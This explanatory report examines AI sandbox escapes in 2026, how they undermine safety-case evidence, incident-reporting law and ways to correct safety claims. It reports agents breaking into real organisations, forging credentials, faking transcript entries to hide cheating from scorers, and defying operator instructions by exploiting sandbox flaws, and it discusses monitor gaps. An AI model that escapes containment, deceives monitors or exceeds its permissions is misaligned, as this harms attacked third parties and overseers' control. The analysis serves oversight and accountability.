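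It is legitimate to keep a conclusion after losing some of the evidence for it, but the replacement evidence should be checked too. OpenAI supplied the other scores, and a model that cheats in METR's tests may also cheat in OpenAI's. A trend shows what to expect of a typical new model but can miss an unusual one. METR's conclusion was a reasonable judgement, but it rested on weaker evidence than a successful measurement would have provided. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

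### Example 2: an escape as evidence of ability

A developer can also learn something new about the model from a leak. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that M has the hacking ability in question, and then learns that M got out of its sandbox. How much the developer should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the escape was if M has the ability than if it doesn't.

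Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(ability | escape) = P(escape | ability) × P(ability) ÷ P(escape)

In the first version of the example, M defeated a working boundary. The developer estimates that a model with the ability would do this during the test 30% of the time, and a model without it 1% of the time. The prior probability that M has the ability is 10%, so the overall chance of an escape is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.039. The new probability that M has the ability is 0.03 ÷ 0.039, or 77%.

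In the second version, the evaluators had left the boundary open. A capable model would still go outside 30% of the time, but a less capable one would now do so 20% of the time, because getting out takes no skill. The overall chance of a model going outside is 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.21, so the new probability that the model is capable is only 0.03 / 0.21, or about 14%.

In the first version, the developer should at least withdraw a claim that M lacks the ability, and may have to reverse it. In the second, the escape reveals little about M's ability, so the developer can focus on whether the leak spoiled the evidence.

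These probabilities are invented, and real estimates would be rough. If a model without the ability had a 5% chance of defeating the boundary instead of 1%, the answer would fall from 77% to 40%. Two estimates that sound equally cautious can lead to different decisions, so the developer should show the answer for a range of values.

The calculation can also go wrong in several ways:

- The starting figure of 10% may rely on M's earlier failures. If some of those runs were contaminated, the developer has to revise the starting figure first.
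- The two likelihoods must describe the whole test. A model that gets 100 chances is more likely to escape at least once than a model that gets one.
- Help from other agents, as in OpenAI's July runs, makes an escape weaker evidence of what one model can do alone.
- Getting out of a sandbox and taking over a company network may require different skills.

What a model does after leaving an open sandbox needs a separate assessment. Anthropic reported that Claude broke into the three organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. The break-ins would reverse a claim that the models couldn't compromise a weakly defended company, but not a claim that they couldn't compromise a well-defended one.

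### Example 3: a count that is not an escape rate

Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or 4.3 per 100,000. There are several reasons for a developer not to use this figure in a safety case as the chance that a model escapes from a sandbox.

The six runs were not independent, because four came from one evaluation and hit the same company. Counting incidents instead of runs halves the rate to 2.1 per 100,000. More importantly, the rate differs greatly between environments, which an average over all the runs doesn't show. If evaluators had run that one evaluation 40 times (an invented figure), its break-in rate would have been 10%, more than 2,000 times the average, while the rate in a properly sealed environment might have been close to zero. Someone planning a new test needs the rate for that test's environment.

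The review also missed cases. The January break-in brought the total to seven runs, but dividing seven by 141,006 would be wrong because that run came from transcripts outside the original set. Dividing by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would be worse. The result, 1.5 per 100 million, is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, mainly because the wider search included huge numbers of transcripts from activities unrelated to hacking, not because Claude became safer between July and September.

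The July total covers only runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It excludes runs in sealed environments, so it cannot measure how often a working boundary fails. It also does not measure how often models misuse an open connection, unless all 141,006 runs had one.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* likewise cautions that neither Anthropic's record nor OpenAI's establishes a recurrence rate. A safety case can still use the count as a minimum, citing "at least seven runs in which Claude broke into real systems" as proof that such failures happen. To estimate a rate for M, the developer would have to define the event, list every run in which it could have occurred, and report results for each environment separately.

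### What developers have restated

Anthropic has published the clearest revision so far, changing its explanation of why its models attacked real organisations. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. On 31 August, it said it was still analysing them in depth. In September, it concluded that the behaviour reflected two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

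Experiments on the transcripts supported the change. Researchers restarted a model from a point in its original run and altered the evidence it saw. When they gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

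The experiments also weakened Anthropic's suggestion in July that newer models might behave better. When researchers restarted the run in which the internal research model had stopped by itself, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic has since found other evidence of improvement. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well these rates predict their behaviour on the real internet.

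Anthropic withdrew its explanation and replaced it with a less favourable one. It kept narrower claims, including that each model had worked alone, pursued only its assigned task and not tried to hide what it did. Anthropic was assessing its own models and describes its severity ratings as subjective. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently.

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk also changed, but the incidents explain only part of the change. Anthropic had already raised the rating in April, before it knew of any break-in, when it described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It cited the model's greater ability and autonomy, and errors in Anthropic's own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

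Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on an earlier "very low" assessment of Claude Fable 5 and reported no new concerning properties in Opus 5. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 5* quotes the fuller rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The card is dated 24 July, the day Anthropic finished identifying its first three incidents. A card that long takes more than a day to write, so the rating probably reflected evidence from before the search for incidents.

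Three weeks later, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering February to July, in which it raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a news report carried by Webull, the company attributed the change partly to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cyber evaluations. It had also seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic still considered catastrophic harm from the known behaviours unlikely. Neither label is defined by a number, so outsiders cannot tell how much the estimate changed or how much of the change came from the incidents.

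Other revisions in the same report had different causes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic retroactively changed its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months. The company also became less confident in its "low" rating for automated AI research, in part because models had outgrown its best tests. Attributing every change in the report to leaking sandboxes would overstate what the leaks showed.

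OpenAI's technical report distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the July attack from that of the research model, which did most of the damage. One Sol agent reproduced an attack another agent worked out, and used it to run code on a Hugging Face server. Its attempts to gain broader access failed. The episode shows that Sol could carry out parts of a real intrusion, but not that it could have done so alone, because Sol agents also took part in the shared message board. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the episode is more direct evidence of the model's underlying ability than of how the product customers use would behave.

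OpenAI's withdrawal of ExploitGym does not by itself restate Sol's earlier results. Readers should treat any ExploitGym score for Sol from the affected period as suspended unless OpenAI has identified which of the runs behind it were sound.

OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical after the incident, but the timing alone does not make that rating a restatement. The agents that regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra. OpenAI describes that model as distinct, with different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Their actions are therefore weak evidence about Astra, and a more capable model could have been rated Critical even if no sandbox had ever leaked. To count the rating as a consequence of the incident, a reviewer would need either a statement from OpenAI that the incident changed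 its assessment or test results for Astra from before and after the incident.

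## Reporting a failure and correcting earlier statements

Once M's developer knows which claims the leak affects, it has to tell other people. It may have to warn anyone M harmed, report the incident to a government, and send a correction to everyone who relied on the old claim. Doing one of these doesn't remove the need to do the others. A blog post doesn't count as a filing with a regulator, and a regulator that receives a confidential report won't forward it to customers.

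| Duty | Owed by the developer to | Deadline | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn those harmed | Organisations whose systems or accounts the model reached | None in the AI laws | Contracts, general liability law and company policy |
| Report the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (to a suitable authority, such as the police) | SB 53 |
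| Report the incident | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | RAISE Act, from 2027 |
| Report the incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Act and Code of Practice |
| Correct the safety argument | The AI Office | A reasonable time to revise the model report, then five business days to hand it over | Code of Practice |
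| Correct public claims | Customers and the public | None fixed | SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and contracts |

### Warning the people affected

SB 53 and the EU Code set deadlines for developers to inform governments, but not for informing the victim. Data protection law only partly fills this gap. Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that controls the personal data must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach. When a model breaks into a company, that duty falls mainly on the company, which can't act until it knows about the breach. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July cases had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

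Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record. OpenAI's first contact about the stolen credentials still helped, because the two companies found the same credentials and the same outside storage account in their separate investigations. A useful warning therefore includes the accounts, credentials and times involved, and anything the model left behind.

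OpenAI leaves most decisions about reporting to judgement. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, staff check whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is "advisable". The incident plan in its August technical report would specify who decides whether to notify affected parties "where appropriate". Neither document sets a deadline in days.

### What California and New York count as an incident

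SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

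Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and no public estimate puts the damage close to the Act's $1 billion threshold. The remaining ground for reporting it under the Act is deception. Agents faked some entries in their transcripts, and The Jerusalem Post quotes the outside investigators' finding that the agents did "extensive research" on covering their tracks. The Act's exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception.

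It is less clear whether the agents were subverting OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI says they were trying to hide their cheating from the scorer. A regulator could answer that agents also forged administrator credentials, which deceived an access control. The regulator would then have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about both points. If the incident qualified, the report was due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked its models to the attack. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

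Anthropic's three cases are easier to judge. California probably required no report on the database that Claude Opus 4.7 entered, the harmful package that Claude Mythos 5 published, or the application that the research model broke into. No injury is known, the damage was far below the threshold, and Anthropic found that none of the models had tried to hide what it did. Because the definition of a reportable incident depends on catastrophic harm, a developer can lose containment and its models can break into three organisations without the developer having to report it to the state.

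New York's RAISE Act was not in force that summer. Its final text follows California's definition closely but allows only 72 hours to report, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's deadline would have been 23 July. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 had a broader definition, which covered a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face incident would have fitted that definition much better.

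### What the EU counts as an incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

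The Hugging Face intrusion fits the five-day category best, so the first report would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI could argue that the Act's own definition doesn't include cybersecurity breaches, so the breach also had to cause one of the listed harms. It could also argue that these duties apply to models on the EU market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for sale. The second objection is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that ran code on a Hugging Face server. On balance, OpenAI probably had to report on Sol.

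Anthropic's deadline would have been 29 July, five days after it identified the cases. The Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 cases were both breaches, but the Code leaves open whether either was "serious". The third case involved an unreleased research model, so it may fall outside the duty.

All of these deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that never reads its transcripts has no deadline. Anthropic held records of break-ins for about three months before it searched them, and that delay would not have made its report late under any of these laws. Developers that monitor well have to report sooner, which gives a company under pressure a reason to monitor less.

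### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a federal bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its models as the attackers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules for developers that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training computation cost more than $100 million. These developers would have to be able to shut down their models, and would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

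Under the bill, covered incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. Reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws. A company under an emergency order would have to tell its users, but the bill does not require anyone to warn a company hacked by a model.

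The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". All the break-ins at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's cases began in structured tests. One could argue that the exclusion ends when a model leaves the controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing inside one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would point to that phrase. The bill's emergency powers also require a covered incident, so the exclusion could prevent the government from ordering a shutdown while a test is out of control.

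The bill also leaves a gap for internal models. It covers companies that make "such technology" available to third parties, but the research model that ran most of the July agents was not available to any third party. The text posted by Lieu's office is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters were probably not thinking of this kind of incident. Congress could cover such incidents by limiting the exclusion to tests that affect nobody outside the agreed environment.

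On 6 August, Lieu said that the continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That is the latest public step found, and the bill is not law. Roll Call (2026) reported in July that Congress had no consensus on a federal framework for AI. In late June, Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

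### How quickly developers gave notice

| Case | When the developer learned of it | When it told those affected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in OpenAI's package service | 5 July | 6 July (the software's maker) | 1 day |
| Hugging Face | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | 20 July | 1 day or less |
| Anthropic's three cases | By 24 July | From 27 July | About 3 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | August | 10 September | 10 to 40 days |
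| Other organisations OpenAI notified | Not published | By 26 September | Not published |

OpenAI looks prompt in the Hugging Face case if the count starts at the alert on 19 July, because Hugging Face learned who was responsible a day later. That was nine days after the intrusion began and 23 days after an earlier alert on 27 June, after which OpenAI's staff let the test continue. There was no breach to report on 27 June, since no agent had yet broken into Hugging Face's servers. But counting from 19 July measures only how quickly OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face, and leaves out how long OpenAI took to notice the attack.

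Anthropic took about three days to start contacting the organisations and about six to tell the public. The delay in the Medicare case, which concerned a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to defend. OpenAI learned of the activity in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Working out what an agent did on a government website takes time, but a developer can send a short preliminary warning before the investigation is finished. An unnecessary warning wastes a few hours of the recipient's time, whereas logs may expire if a needed warning comes weeks late.

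By then OpenAI was reviewing far more than one attack. It said in a blog post that it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to the Reuters story in Business Standard, *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). The company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expected the review to take months. The count of organisations covers notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian government bodies were among the recipients.

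These 100 cases are not equivalent to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI still describes as the most severe incident it has found. Some may involve agents using a website in ways its owner never intended. Without knowing when OpenAI learned of each one, nobody can judge whether these organisations were told promptly.

The public sometimes learned of failures even later. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly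 used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

### What officials have done

Much of the official response so far has been questions. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August and received an answer on 31 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called that answer insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. He also thought the answer revealed improper sandboxing and flawed security practices. The exchange suggests that a single legislator can learn little by letter, because the company has to be willing to answer.

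Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately on 9 September, after the wiki report. Blumenthal (2026) objected that the agents' campaign to evade safeguards was larger than OpenAI had disclosed, and raised reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Limits on auditing matter to anyone who relies on a safety case, because outside reviewers can correct a developer's claims only within the scope the developer allows. METR and Redwood's review of the July attack, for example, looked mainly at one week.

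Other authorities can open investigations. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The Jerusalem Post reports that Alabama is examining whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke state law. Such inquiries could cover statements that the incident laws miss. For example, a company that told customers its tests were isolated may have misled them even if nobody was hurt.

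The European Commission has requested information, and the Medicare case has led to a hearing in Australia. By early October, none of these inquiries was publicly known to have produced a penalty, a formal finding about whether a developer had reported on time, or an order for a developer to correct a safety claim.

### Correcting the documents

The EU Code sets the clearest duty to correct a safety argument. A developer must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The Code's listed grounds include serious incidents, near misses and developments showing that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A containment failure can meet this test even if it harms nobody. If M's case rested on 100 isolated runs and 40 of them were not isolated, the developer must reassess whether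 its justification still holds.

OpenAI's version is a little looser. Its framework commits the company to updating the report "as appropriate" after completing a new risk assessment. The examples it gives are a material change in the model's abilities, riskier uses, and a serious incident. A faulty test that hurt nobody is not among them, although the general wording would cover it. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update for its most capable models, and it will not consider one necessary if their abilities have not materially changed. That exception is risky after a containment failure, which can invalidate the evidence even if the model has not changed.

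California has no equivalent. A developer files its transparency report at release, and SB 53 does not expressly require a new one when a test proves faulty. The ban on misleading statements gives some protection, because a developer that repeats a claim after learning that the sandbox leaked would struggle to claim good faith. It is less clear whether the ban covers a developer that simply leaves the old system card online.

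OpenAI's update to its first public statement shows how a correction can work. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added a dated update to the same page, explaining that the second model was an internal prototype never intended for release. This clarification mattered to customers, who might otherwise have expected the model to be released within months. OpenAI left the original wording below the update, so readers can see what changed.

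Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changing an account is a failure of reporting only if it is done silently. A dated correction records what the organisation knew at each point and why it changed its mind. It also hurts the company by giving critics and plaintiffs a list of its mistakes. Silent edits are worse for everyone else, because a hospital that approved a model in June based on a claim in its system card has no reason to reread the card in October.

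### A buyer's right to learn that a test was faulty

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. According to the commentary in SC Media, most contracts for AI testing cover one engagement, so the evaluator has to notify a customer only if something went wrong in that customer's own test. If the evaluator finds the fault while working for someone else, the first customer may never hear about it. The commentary proposes three terms.

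The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, covering the version of the environment, the network rules, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether other customers shared the equipment. It would also have to tell the customer about any material fault in a configuration or shared service that the customer's runs used, no matter whose test exposed it. The customer could ask the evaluator to check the customer's past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. The customer would not need to see other customers' confidential information for any of this.

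The last term depends on the first, because an evaluator that has not recorded which runs used which configuration has to reconstruct the answer from whatever logs survive. M's developer faced this problem with the ten runs whose store logs were gone. The proposal gives no retention period and no deadline for notice, so a buyer should add both. The evaluator should keep the records for as long as anyone relies on the result, and it should give notice soon enough for the developer to meet its own legal deadlines. A developer has five days to report a serious breach in Europe, so a 30-day notice period would be too long.

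Evaluators will object to the cost and to the risk of alarming customers over trivial bugs. Requiring reports only for material faults in equipment the customer used would address much of the concern about false alarms, but the cost would remain. Large developers can probably already get this information from their evaluators informally, so smaller buyers gain most from having the right in writing. The commentary is one writer's proposal, and it offers no evidence of how well such terms work in practice.

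A company that buys access to M but not the evaluation has no contract with the evaluator. It needs a matching promise from the developer that, if a test behind a stated safety claim proves faulty, the developer will tell customers which claim is affected and whether it still holds.

### A correction notice for M

M's developer can send the same short notice to customers, regulators and the staff who approve releases, and put it at the top of the system card with the old text still visible below. The notice should leave out technical details that would help someone else get past a similar boundary. The runs and figures come from the review of M's leak.

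| Item | Notice |
|---|---|
| Applies to | The saved version of M named in the system card, and every document that repeats the claim below. Date of this notice: [date]. |
| Old claim | "M cannot complete a multi-step network attack unaided." We based this on 100 runs in which M never took control of a practice network. |
| What failed | From run 61, an unrecorded change gave the test environment a route to the internet. M fetched outside material in five runs. We had stated that nothing crossed the boundary, and that was wrong. |
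| New claim | M never took control of the practice network in 85 runs in which our records show no outside help. Its success rate under those conditions is probably below 3.5%. We withdraw the broader claim that M cannot carry out a network attack. |
| Still unknown | We have no store logs for ten runs, so we don't know whether M had help or reached anyone else's systems in them. We also don't know whether the stronger model we used to check the test had outside help. |
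| What to do now | Do not rely on the old claim for new decisions. If you have already relied on it, review that decision or contact [name]. |
| Next update | We are repeating the stronger model's runs in a repaired environment and will report the result by [date], whatever it is. |

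## How much a safety case should rest on sandboxed tests

M's developer has withdrawn its broad claim and kept a narrow one. To release M, it has to rebuild the rest of the argument. It could repair the sandbox and repeat the tests, rely on the safeguards that come with the product, write a separate safety case for training and testing, or ask outsiders to check its work. It can combine these, but it still has to decide which one the argument will depend on most, because that determines how much the next leak would weaken the safety case.

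### Repairing the sandbox and keeping the argument

People who favour repair can point out that most of the failures disclosed in 2026 came from mistakes that engineers know how to correct, such as a connection left open or an invented company name that matched a real one. Even the leak at OpenAI on 20 September went through a configuration error. These failures don't discredit testing a model with its refusals removed. A developer that gave up these tests would have to guess how strong its safeguards need to be, so it should fix the fault, harden the environment and run the tests again.

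OpenAI strengthened its isolation after July, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. By August, OpenAI had described the intrusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security, and better isolation does not make a model less inclined to look for a way out.

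Configuration errors also matter more as models become more persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Its operators told it to report a result only on the company's messaging system, but the task's public instructions said to post results on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the result on the public site. Earlier models had given up on that step. A sandbox flaw can therefore be harmless for months until staff run a more persistent model in the same sandbox.

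OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with further controls. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to Jaspreet Singh's Reuters story *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Finding a vulnerability doesn't mean that a model has escaped, and outsiders are expected to find some. But they found these after OpenAI, which had strong reason to be thorough, had already made two rounds of repairs.

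Repairing the sandbox is enough to support the narrow claim about M, because that claim covers only one saved version of M in runs that someone has checked. The repair is a poor basis for claims about the next model, which may find sandbox flaws that M missed.

### Arguing from the safeguards on the product

One view is that a decision about release should depend on what the product does, because customers use a version with filters, instructions and monitors that the tested model lacked. An escape by an unrestricted research model would then be weak evidence about whether a hospital or a bank can safely use the commercial one. This is a version of the control argument, which relies on outside measures to prevent harm.

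OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* offers three pieces of evidence for this. First, the company's commercial filters would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym activity as unsafe. Second, a preliminary finding is that models attacked out-of-scope systems less than 1% as often with production software and instructions. Third, OpenAI tested "auto-review" on recorded runs from the incident. Auto-review uses a second model to check actions that need special permission before they are carried out, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

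The 1% figure is relative to a baseline that OpenAI does not give, so the absolute rate is unknown. If half of all runs compromised something at baseline, a little below the share of agents on the July message board that joined the attack, the new rate could be as high as 0.5%. That would still mean about six compromises over 1,200 runs, and in July one agent's discovery was soon available to all the others. OpenAI also reports the improvement once for the software behind ChatGPT and once for Codex, so buyers can't be sure which one the experiment covered.

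A monitor that flags most of the dangerous actions may be enough, since an intrusion takes many steps and the monitor needs to catch only one of them in time. But auto-review sometimes asks the user to confirm a flagged action instead of blocking it, and a user who wants the attack to continue will agree.

OpenAI ran all these checks itself, on an incident it had already studied. It says it used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of the kinds of behaviour seen in July, and a monitor tuned on an incident ought to recognise that incident. The results also need a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every action would have caught the attack too.

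OpenAI described a somewhat better test in its July post on long-horizon models. The company had paused staff access to the persistent model after the model misbehaved. It then recreated a small set of the internal environments where this had happened and ran the model in them again. A new monitor followed the whole session instead of judging one action at a time. The model could react to the safeguards in this test, which it cannot do in a recording. OpenAI caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and judged everything it missed to be of low severity.

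But the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay, so some runs may have contained less to catch. The severity ratings are also open to question. One missed action was a command that, if it hadn't timed out, would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. A reviewer should ask for ratings based on what the model attempted, because a monitor that misses a destructive command has failed even if the command doesn't work.

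OpenAI published the post on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention since it had restored limited access several weeks earlier. On the same day, it linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements can be true, because the attack came from evaluations on which OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning. A safeguard can support claims only about settings where it is running. Evidence about the product can therefore help justify releasing M, but it can't justify testing M with those safeguards off or show that M would be safe if someone stole its weights.

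Under this approach, a developer still needs a sandbox as an isolated place to check whether its safeguards stop dangerous behaviour. M's developer would have a stronger argument if an outside team staged attacks that the monitor's designers had never seen, and published how many the monitor caught, how many it missed and how often it raised a false alarm.

### A safety case for training and testing

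Both approaches are mainly about release, but the harm to people in July came before any release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposes moving the argument earlier. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that new abilities emerge in ways that make the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

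The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. On containment, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to attack their own sandboxes with saved versions of the models they are training, and to test every service a model could access. The requirement to test services addresses the package service that agents used in July.

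A Chinese news report, Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review such a safety case. A colleague writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and separately assessing the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

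The pause plan is the most useful part for containment because it links a defeater to an action. Under such a plan, the engineer who found the open route in M's package store would have halted every training run that used the store, and the developer could have reviewed its published claims afterwards.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation, so the guidelines, read narrowly, might not have required a safety case for those runs. Even on that reading, they would have covered the training runs that leaked in May. OpenAI's November post goes further by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

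Timing is a harder problem. The versions of a model that attack the sandbox early in training are less capable than the final one, so a boundary that holds on the first day may fail in the last week. The developer therefore has to renew the safety case as the model improves. OpenAI's wording allows for this because it applies to continuing a run as well as starting one.

Everyone with a veto also works for the company, which loses ground to competitors whenever it pauses. OpenAI acknowledged this pressure on 30 November, when it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before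 building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common limits would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but a developer could meet this first threshold with a sandbox that leaks.

A dissent report also needs staff who feel free to dissent. Around the time OpenAI published its training guidelines, it dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that firing people for conduct that had been normal a month earlier would create fear and weaken accountability to third parties. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive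 information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is, an employee asked to write the next dissent report may hesitate. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings expose the risks of self-policing.

### What outside checkers would examine

A developer can address the problem of self-policing by giving access to people it does not employ. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see some of the internal material that OpenAI's researchers see, including saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee. In *OpenAI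 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of that promise.

Apollo has the most detailed published plan. Six of its staff will spend four months examining four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
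- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim overlaps with the assumption that monitors would notice an escape. The four claims don't include the isolation of the test environments, although every test Apollo relies on will depend on it. Goodfire's work mainly concerns what happens inside the model during training.

The terms of publication also limit what Apollo can report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a sandbox was open for a week, but the logs have expired and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can't report that the sandbox was open, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its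 conclusions.

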